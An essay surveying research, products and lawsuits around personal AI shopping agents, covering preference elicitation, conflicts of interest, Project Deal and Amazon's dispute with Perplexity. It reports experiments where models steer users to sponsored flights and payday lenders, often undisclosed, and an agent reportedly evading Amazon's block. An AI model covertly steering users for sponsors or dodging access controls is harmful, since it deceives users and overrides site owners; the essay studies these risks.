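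*AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents on this problem with artificial users who are instructed to withhold some preferences until the agent mentions the specific feature. An agent that asks only about the general category never learns these preferences. Real people mostly behave this way because they haven't thought of the feature. Some may not have a preference yet. Someone buying health insurance for the first time may have no view about deductibles, and *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help such people construct their preferences as well as elicit them. That seems right, but a preference that an agent helped to form can't be used as evidence that the agent's help was good.

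Questions also take time, and *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that spreads them out by taking feedback both before and after it acts. The agent discards remarks that contain no information about preferences and saves the rest as notes that it can later revise. Corrections after it acts are useful when a user's tastes have changed and the agent has no reason to ask. But they can't undo some actions, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket, and the experiments used language models as simulated users, so they don't show whether people would tire of answering.

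Showing users the inferred profile takes less of their time. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a structured record of preferences is easier to inspect and revise than one stored as a string of numbers. Users can catch plain errors this way, such as an entry saying they like golf when it is their brother who does. They are less likely to catch a flattering or half-true entry, just as the viewer might say "sure" to wanting a healthier relationship with screens. The agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* could also infer their users' wealth from the inbox, so a user could delete "wealthy" from the profile and still get the expensive flights. A profile would be more useful if it also showed what each entry had changed, for example "I left out 40 cheaper flights because I thought you would want a direct one". Whether users should have a right to contest such entries is a separate question from whether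 they would notice them.

Confirmation is most valuable for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents, many respondents wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. Users differ in how often they want to be asked, and *PrefIx* (2026) distinguishes those who want to confirm every action, those who want to confirm once for a group of related actions, and those who want the agent to proceed without asking. No single rule will suit every user, but an agent could reasonably insist on asking before it spends $600, even if its user has approved the last 20 grocery orders.

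What an agent shows the user when asking for confirmation matters more than how often it asks. Priyanshu and colleagues illustrate their study with a user who asks for the most affordable flight to Chicago. Without personal information, the agent recommends a $91 ticket. After reading three emails about finance, it recommends a $601 business-class ticket. If the agent asks only "Book this flight for $601?", the user has no reason to suspect a mistake. If it asks "Book this flight for $601, or the cheapest one for $91?", the user would spot the mistake immediately, and the agent would learn something new from the answer. Of the three remedies, this kind of confirmation looks the most promising, because the user gives something up whichever ticket they choose.

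Keeping control can also lead to worse results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played negotiation games with different kinds of AI help. Asked which they would use again, 107 picked an adviser and 47 picked a delegate that acted for them, although the delegate had produced the best results. Some of them may simply have enjoyed making their own decisions. But together with Ellis and Huang's finding that subjects couldn't tell which agent predicted them better, these choices suggest that users' satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence of its accuracy.

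### Comparing agents with institutions directly

Su and colleagues found that an hour-long interview didn't help a model predict people's answers to dilemmas, and Ellis and Huang found that 13 choices slightly improved predictions about lotteries. None of these studies compares a personal agent with the institution it would replace, so they don't show whether an agent would choose the viewer's evening videos better than the video service does.

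A direct test would randomly assign existing users of a service to one of four ways of filling the same feed. The first group would keep the service's own recommender. The second would get a personal agent that had only the service's records about the user. The third would get an agent that also had the user's records from elsewhere, and the fourth would get one that could talk to the user as well. If the agent beat the service only in the fourth group, its advantage would come from conversation, not from better reasoning about clicks. All the systems would need the same goal, such as choosing videos that viewers will be glad the next morning to have watched, because otherwise a difference in goals could be mistaken for a difference in understanding.

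The researchers would have to measure more than predicted clicks. Besides collecting ratings the next morning, they could compare what viewers watched each evening with what they had planned at lunchtime. Viewers should also see the results of more than one system before choosing which to keep, because people are bad at guessing which one suits them. To limit the feedback problem, each system would sometimes have to show options it ranked low. The experiment should also include people whose tastes are unusual for their age or income, because a system that relies on averages will do well on everyone else.

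Such a study is difficult because, as Wang and colleagues point out, privacy prevents anyone from publishing a person's combined searches, purchases and viewing as a shared dataset. Their participants instead kept the raw data on their own computers and reported only summary results, and a larger study could do the same.

Viewers' lunchtime plans may conflict with their morning ratings, and people who trust the choice a viewer makes at eleven in the evening will object to using either as the measure. The researchers should therefore say before they start which measure would count as success. If an agent predicted the next click better than the video service but left viewers no happier in the morning and no closer to their plans, it would only have learned to do what the service already does.

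## Whose interests a personal agent serves

An agent can understand its user very well and still serve someone else's interests. Suppose the nightly viewer watches videos on Instagram and asks Muse to help them stop. Meta owns both Muse and Instagram, and it earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from its apps for each American user, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If Muse helps this viewer watch less, Meta earns less from them on Instagram.

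Krier expects competition to solve this problem. Users who find that their agent favours its maker can switch to another, so disloyal agents will lose customers if switching is easy. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) are much less hopeful in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or rivals trying to replace them, to control the most successful agents, and they think users will find it hard to leave.

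### Representatives and go-betweens

Kapoor and colleagues compare agents with human intermediaries. A representative acts for one principal, as a lawyer should, while a go-between deals with two or more, like a matchmaker. Since a matchmaker can be fair to both sides, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it controls what the two sides can do. eBay, for example, blocks users from sharing contact details, which makes it harder for them to deal with each other directly. On this account, today's large platforms are go-betweens that serve their own interests and set the terms for everyone else.

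A platform agent would be in the same position, with fewer checks on it. Someone who has stayed in a flat through Airbnb can arrange a second visit directly with the owner, and a shopper can read about a product elsewhere before buying it. People who leave booking and shopping to an agent do less checking themselves, so they are less likely to notice if it favours sellers who have paid the company, or the company's own products.

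An agent that has worked for someone for years also has a lot of information about them, such as which airline they refuse to fly with and which friends they always make time for. A new agent would have none of this information, so it would serve them worse at first even if it were more loyal. Krier's argument depends on easy switching, but if Kapoor and colleagues are right, switching gets harder as an agent gathers more information about its user.

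Established companies already have users, records of how those users work, and expensive AI investments that have to earn a return. Agents give newcomers an unusually good chance to displace these companies, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. But newcomers such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves, so competition could replace one platform with another without making agents more loyal to their users.

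### Hidden principals

A personal agent may serve principals its user doesn't know about. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes developers, platforms and advertisers as possible "shadow principals", whose aims shape what an agent does while its user believes no one else controls it. A developer can influence the agent by training it, a platform by controlling what information the agent sees, and an advertiser by paying either of them.

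Advertisers now pay websites to reach people, and that money buys less when an agent reads the page instead. Stocker and Lehr suggest that advertisers may shift this spending to AI developers. Advertisers could also try to reach the agent itself. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver ads to agents through the tools the agents use.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that an agent's effects depend heavily on whether it works within one platform or across several. They distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling shoe" agents, which a business provides on its own premises. A hotel chain's agent may be excellent at finding a quiet room, but the chain gains nothing from having the agent mention a cheaper hotel across the road. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild expects agents that consumers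 control to become the norm, but warns that platforms could keep switching costs high by restricting how agents communicate.

An agent that works across platforms could compare the two hotels, but it wouldn't necessarily put the user's interests first. Muse, for example, can buy from many shops, and Meta plans to charge those shops when Muse buys from them.

### How companies pay for agents

*Designing Loyalty* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Muse and Dots, two of the most prominent consumer agents at the end of 2026, have different sources of income.

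Meta launched Muse in September with a free version, subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and no ads (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in October that the company had no plans for ads in Muse (李, *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*). Meta planned to charge a fee on sales but had not yet announced how large it would be, which sellers would pay it or when it would start.

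OpenAI sells Dots as part of its subscriptions. At first only Pro subscribers could use them, but on 2 December OpenAI added them to the $20-a-month Plus plan at no extra cost (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists business plans that include them.

Advertising helps pay for the cheaper versions of ChatGPT. When OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026, it put them on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus or above, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It chooses them partly from the topic of the conversation and past chats, and also considers advertisers' bids. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the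 company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Subscriptions alone may not pay for a product on that scale.

A company that charges subscribers for an agent can also earn money from sellers. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, it said it would take a small fee from the merchant on each one. If OpenAI charged sellers for what Dots buy, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as Meta.

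A sales commission is less of a problem than advertising in one way, because if every seller pays the same percentage, the company gains nothing by sending a user to one shop over another with the same price. But it still earns more from a sale than from no sale, and more from an expensive product than a cheap one. A 5% commission would be $30.05 on the $601 business-class ticket from Priyanshu and colleagues' study, and $4.55 on the $91 ticket. The agents in that study favoured expensive flights for wealthy users even though no seller was paying them, so an expensive recommendation doesn't prove that an agent is disloyal to its user. But a company that earns a commission has less reason to correct this bias.

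Sellers would also benefit from knowing the most a user is willing to pay. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of using personal data to set a different price for each customer. Meta says it keeps what users tell Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this separation is a policy that the system doesn't enforce, at least until Meta releases a planned version that prevents the company from seeing inside the user's workspace.

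### Experiments with sponsored options

Outsiders usually can't see what instructions a company gives its agent, so researchers have created conflicts of interest in experiments. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model acts as a booking assistant for a travel site that has sponsorship agreements with three airlines. When a user wants to fly to Mumbai, the model sees a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. Its instructions gently encourage it to favour sponsors.

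Maier and colleagues ran this test 100 times on each of 12 models. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Their rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 53.0%.

In another version, the user had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time, and 72% of those replies did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. In a third version, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial trouble. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers counted any mention of a lender, even a warning, as promotion, but a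 check of 30 replies suggested this made little difference.

These results show that many models will follow a company's instructions at the user's expense, but they aren't evidence that any company gives such instructions. The newest commercial models may also behave differently.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect on people. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked one by chance.

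| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

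The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero. The order of the books had little effect, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each condition, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that persuaded participants valued their books as much as the others did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test can miss large losses. Someone persuaded to take a book worth $3 to them, when they would otherwise have found one worth $6, would keep either book rather than take $1.

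When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points with the search page. Some participants may have realised that the book didn't suit them, and others may have resented the manipulation.

A platform can also influence agents it doesn't control. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how shopping agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond to prices, positions and promotions. The agents were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" but more likely to choose those the platform endorsed, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A shop that sold endorsements could therefore influence even an agent that serves only its user.

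### What competition requires

Competition between agents is already strong. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the wider release of Dots as part of this competition, and users benefit when companies offer more for the same price. Even an agent with a conflict of interest can be useful. *AI agents can save you money* (NPR, 2026) gives the example of Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston. His Muse noticed that a shop had cut the price of shirts he had just bought, then suggested wording that got him a $54.11 refund.

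Users can see price and refunds, but they may not see what an agent left out. Suppose someone makes 40 purchases a year through a free agent that costs them an average of $10 more per purchase than a loyal agent would, or $400 a year. A loyal agent with a $240 annual subscription would leave them $160 better off. If they could see this, they would switch, as Krier expects.

Now suppose the user can't tell which agents are loyal. Disloyal companies will advertise loyalty too, and if the user thinks only half of such claims are true, they expect a subscription to save them $200, which is less than its price. They keep the free agent, and a company selling a loyal one loses a customer who would have benefited from it. This is Akerlof's used-car problem, with loyal agents in place of sound cars.

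Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that people are poor at noticing when an agent serves someone else's interests. Fewer than a quarter of those in the ordinary persuasion condition reported any bias, and chatbot users were more satisfied than those who used the search page. People who choose an agent by how satisfied they feel could therefore choose the wrong one, much as Ellis and Huang's subjects failed to pick the agent that predicted them better.

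Agents could also make checking easier. When users in Maier and colleagues' tests asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for OpenAI's. But the models had only two flights to compare. With 200 flights, a disloyal agent could choose which ones to include, so it would be safer to ask a second company's agent to price the same trip. This works for flights because they are easy to compare. A second agent would also help a person in financial trouble find the cheapest payday loan, but it might not tell them to avoid payday loans.

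Even a user who detects an agent's disloyalty may keep using it. If teaching a new agent takes effort worth $300 to the user, and switching saves $160 a year, the user would need almost two years to break even. If they could transfer what the old agent had learned and reduce the effort to $50, they would break even in about four months. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to consider applying data portability rules to agents.

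### Subscriptions, duties and disclosure

A company that earns its money from subscriptions has good reason to keep its users happy. But subscriptions remove the conflict of interest only if the company gives up income from sellers, and Muse's paying users have no guarantee of that. In the theoretical model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), ads make a platform's cheaper plans less attractive, which lets it charge more for an ad-free plan that hasn't improved. A flat subscription also creates another conflict, because an agent that stops searching early saves the company computing costs.

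Stanford HAI proposes imposing a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare. Like trustees, these companies would be fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve first. The duty could forbid a company from taking money to recommend a worse product, even if users couldn't detect the payment.

The duty would be less useful when the user's interests are unclear. A court could easily decide that a traveller who asked for the cheapest flight should get it. It would find it harder to decide whether loyalty to the nightly viewer means enforcing the limit they set at lunchtime or playing the video they ask for at eleven. It could still ban Meta from making Muse less helpful in order to protect Instagram's revenue, since that would be disloyal under either interpretation.

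Companies currently have no general obligation to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest, according to Stanford HAI. Salvi and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that labels would protect users if the agent could still argue for the sponsored product. OpenAI's ads in ChatGPT, though, appear below an answer that they are not supposed to influence. If OpenAI keeps to that rule, the ads are closer to the sponsored placements in the experiment, which had little effect.

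Some influence is hard to label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes an agent that advises a user to check reviews before buying, which may be sensible or may be a way to send them to a particular review site. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines influence through the questions an agent asks. An agent paid by an airline could ask a traveller about legroom but never about price. Its recommendation would fit everything the traveller had said, and no sentence in the conversation would be false.

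Disclosure to auditors may therefore be more useful than disclosure to users, because an auditor could read the agent's instructions and the company's contracts with sellers. A label for users is unlikely to summarise these well.

### Agents that users control

Kapoor and colleagues prefer removing the conflict to regulating it. Their "agent advocates" would serve only their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Open-weight agents already exist in some form, since Stanford HAI mentions open-source ones such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Kapoor and colleagues also want publicly funded models and computing power, because companies such as Meta may block uses of their models that take revenue from their platforms.

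An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't necessarily serve its user. In Maier and colleagues' tests, open-weight models recommended expensive flights because the travel site had written their instructions. A user who ran the same model at home would write the instructions, so a sponsor couldn't use them to influence the agent, although sellers could still try to influence it through the web pages and tools it uses. A private agent may not serve its user either. Meta's planned confidential version of Muse could hide a user's conversations from Meta and still favour sellers who pay a fee.

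Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company that builds agent advocates might later turn them into platform agents, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Many people may also prefer a large company's agent for its convenience. Their best reply is that loyalty is a matter of degree, so partial progress towards user control is still worthwhile.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

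Stocker and Lehr argue that good governance will require ways to measure whether agents serve their users. Meta's planned fee offers an unusually good opportunity to measure this. If Meta introduced the fee for a randomly chosen half of its sellers, researchers could send Muse identical requests from test accounts and see whether it became more likely to recommend those sellers and less likely to suggest buying nothing. If recommendations didn't change, fears about commissions would look exaggerated, at least for Muse.

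Any cost to users should be compared with what they would otherwise have paid. Rothschild complains that researchers often judge agents against a nearly all-knowing ideal, when the real alternative may be a tired person on a shopping site full of ads. An agent that costs its user $10 more than a perfectly loyal one could still save them $30 compared with shopping without an agent.

A second experiment could test whether competition corrects disloyalty. One group of users would get an independent estimate of how much they lose through their agent's conflicts of interest, a second would get a way to transfer their profile to a rival agent, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. If Krier is right, the estimate alone would lead many users to leave a disloyal agent. If users left only when they could also transfer their profile, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about lock-in,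 and portability rules would help. If most stayed even with both, the case for a legal duty of loyalty would be much stronger.

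## Who has an agent, and what the agent can reach

A loyal agent helps only people who have one, and it can't buy from a shop that refuses to deal with it. On Krier's street, a household without an agent would have nothing to name its price when a truck approached. Some researchers use the term "agentic inequality" for the differences that arise when some people have better agents or more agents than others, or have none at all.

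### When one agent is better than another

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The goods included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and the employees could not step in. The employees then met to swap the goods.

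Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees learned about this only after completing a survey. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

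The table shows how results differed when Opus represented someone instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
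| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates cover only items that sold, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding promising deals.

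Employees barely noticed the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, although with so few people the true share preferring Opus could be as high as three quarters. Some may also have cared more about what they ended up with than about a few dollars, so someone who paid $3 too much for a book they wanted to read could reasonably rank that market first.

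Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's demographics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. If they are right, people would not be equally well represented even if they all used the same model.

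Unequal agents also make prices harder to interpret as preferences. Suppose two streets have identical residents, and each street's residents need at least $6 in total to put up with a truck, while the detour costs the truck company $9. Any price between $6 and $9 leaves both sides better off. Strong agents might get $8.80 for one street and weak agents $6.20 for the other. A council that relied on these prices would conclude that residents of the first street value quiet more, and might spend its money on a bypass there.

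The second street still gains from its deal. A street whose agents failed to reach one would gain nothing, and the truck would take a needlessly expensive detour. We can't learn from Project Deal how people without an agent would do, because everyone in it had one. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues, not with businesses trying to make a profit.

### Shops that turn agents away

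Even the best agent needs access to the stores where its user wants to shop. Amazon has contested that access in court since November 2025, when it sued the AI start-up Perplexity over its web browser, Comet.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), writing for a federal appeals panel, describes how Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

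According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the Assistant identified itself.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. An appeals court suspended the order and then, on 4 August, overturned it.

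The federal law punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that access means entering a computer system, and that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The user enters the store through the browser, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon cited a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, but the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

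The digital rights group EFF called the decision legally and technically correct. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

The decision is narrow, however. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent could count as entering Amazon's servers itself. An agent that runs on the user's device, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, may therefore have a stronger legal position than one that connects from its developer's data centre. The decision also does not require Amazon to serve agents, and Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

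Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

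Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's agent, the evening before. Customers who sent it to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Some of Amazon's reasons would apply to any careful shop. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Amazon may well be able to use its records to predict some purchases better than a new agent can. But a customer who has just changed their diet may want suggestions that aren't based on past purchases. Customers also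 can't find out which system infers their preferences better if Amazon admits only its own.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to exclude rivals. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) mentions Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, and its Buy For Me tool, which buys from other brands inside Amazon's app. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship.

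A block can also distort what an observer learns about the user. Suppose an agent buys a kettle for $30 at another shop because it can't see the same one on Amazon for $24. The user pays $6 more, and an observer could infer from the purchase history that they prefer the other shop. A later agent that learned from this history might keep buying there even after Amazon lifts the block.

### Access to the user's own records

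An agent that has little information about its user can make odd mistakes. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well from a short interview, but his past purchases would have shown that he didn't need another.

The European right to data portability, which lets people get a copy of their data, helps with this, but it wouldn't let Muse place an order on Amazon. That would take an interoperability rule, which requires a service to work with outside software. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States had no broad federal law on consumer privacy and that the government had mostly refrained from regulating platforms. American users therefore depend more on state laws and on what companies choose to allow.

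A fuller record also exposes more about the user. An agent that shops in someone's Amazon account can see their orders and addresses, and Comet sends its screenshots to Perplexity. Kapoor and colleagues argue that existing recommenders usually do little harm to any one person because they rely on statistical patterns across huge groups. A company whose agent had years of a user's intimate conversations could manipulate that user much more effectively.

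Krier thinks privacy technology can make these risks manageable and gives two examples. With a zero-knowledge proof, the family on the truck's street could prove that a doctor had diagnosed asthma without revealing who is ill. Differential privacy adds random noise to a group's statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one member. But these methods mainly protect users from outsiders, and the agent itself still has to use the information. Bargaining can also reveal that information. If one household asks for $4 per truck and its ten neighbours ask for 20 cents, anyone who sees the prices can guess that someone in that household has a health problem.

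People who leave few digital records face the opposite difficulty. A sensible system that has little information about someone will partly assume that they resemble other people. One common way to do this is to combine the user's own average with that of a wider group:

estimate = (n × user's average + k × group's average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of the user, and k sets how much weight the group gets. Suppose k is 10, and a user spends an average of $20 on restaurant meals while the group spends $50. After 90 meals, the system estimates that the user likes to spend $23. After two meals, it estimates $45. This method makes smaller errors on average than relying on two meals alone, but it makes its largest errors for people with both short records and unusual tastes. They might include people who pay in cash, share a phone or have recently moved to a new country.

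A few good questions could make up for much of what is missing from a user's record, since Ellis and Huang's agent needed only two informative choices to match one that had read a prompt. A user with a thin record may therefore be better off with an agent that asks about restaurants than with one that requires access to their bank account.

### Vouchers, public models and rules on access

Krier accepts that poorer people may have worse agents at first, and compares the solution to public defenders, whom governments provide for defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Governments or charities could fund a basic agent for everyone. They could also issue vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, so that people could choose among competing providers. Krier would subsidise agents generously for voting, healthcare and education, but not for arguments over parking or lawn ornaments.

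Such vouchers require someone to decide which matters are essential. For the family with the asthmatic child, negotiating with delivery trucks is a medical matter, though it sounds like a minor commercial one. Krier recognises that defining essential services centrally brings back the planner he wants to avoid. The more serious objection is that vouchers reward good providers only if people can recognise them. Parents can visit a school and talk to other parents, but Project Deal's participants couldn't reliably pick out the better agent even when they could see their results from all four markets. A voucher scheme would need published, independent tests of agents' performance.

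Krier's alternative is to give everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use on whatever they consider important. This avoids defining essential services, and he suggests combining it with targeted support where equal participation is a constitutional right. The main difficulty is that the allowance does not limit how much computing power others can use. If a landlord's agent can consider a thousand offers while a tenant's allowance covers ten, the tenant is better off than with no agent but may still end up with a lease that favours the landlord.

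Kapoor and colleagues want publicly funded models and computing power, which would remove one conflict of interest but could create another. A claimant who wants to challenge a welfare office's decision might hesitate to use an agent that the same government pays for. Governments also pay public defenders, but public defenders have professional duties to their clients and some independence from prosecutors. A public agent would need comparable safeguards.

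Open standards would let agents from different companies communicate, and agents could carry credentials that describe their capabilities and confirm they meet minimum requirements. This would address Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves. Kapoor and colleagues add that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability, which would protect users of Haiku agents from Opus agents. But it would also shut them out of many deals, since large companies are likely to use strong agents. And if credentials were expensive to obtain, or platforms accepted only those of a few big developers, the credentials would exclude the small providers they were meant to help.

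Kapoor and colleagues use net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, as a model for competition rules. Regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use, and perhaps require a separate channel for authorised agents. The main argument against this is Amazon's warning about destructive agents. It has some force, because a shop that must admit every agent can't protect its customers from a bad one. Regulators could meet this objection by letting shops exclude agents that fail a security test, provided the shop's own agent must pass the same test. Amazon could then refuse an agent that mishandles passwords, but not one that merely ignores its personalised pages.

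### People without a representative

Institutions often misread people, but many of their protections also cover people who have no one to negotiate for them. A ban on trucks protects an asthmatic child whether or not the family has an agent. A safety rule covers a worker who is bad at bargaining, and a posted price is the same for a confident shopper and a shy one.

Agents could weaken this last protection. Suppose a shop sells a lamp to 100 customers for $20 each. If 80 of them get agents that negotiate the price down to $18, the shop would have to charge the other 20 customers $28 to take the same $2,000. It couldn't do this if those customers could easily buy the lamp elsewhere for less. Agents might instead help people who don't have one, because a shop that lowers its advertised price to attract agents lowers it for everyone. People without agents therefore have more to fear from agents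 that negotiate private discounts than from agents that compare public prices.

Institutions also respond more to people who can make themselves heard. Krier observes that a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the wealthy Hamptons, even where the harm in the favela would be greater. A welfare office that takes an unclaimed benefit as a sign that nobody wants it fails the people who most need a representative. Even a mediocre agent would help them by filling in the form. Bargaining between agents is therefore safest when it adds to a minimum level of protection that people have with or without an agent. If it replaced the ban on trucks, a family without an agent would have nothing to keep the trucks away.

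### Whether the gaps will shrink

Krier expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The free version of Muse and the inclusion of Dots in OpenAI's $20 plan are early signs of falling prices. But a second phone adds little to the first, while an agent with more computing power may be able to search longer and prepare better for a negotiation. Lawyers may be a closer comparison, because a client's result can depend on how good the other side's lawyer is.

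Cheaper agents could make everyone better off without narrowing the gap. They would probably help a lot with tasks such as claiming a benefit, where the user isn't competing with anyone. In bargaining, the effect depends on whether extra ability stops mattering at some point. For example, two very good agents might both work out the most a buyer would pay for a used lamp, and a still better agent would then gain nothing.

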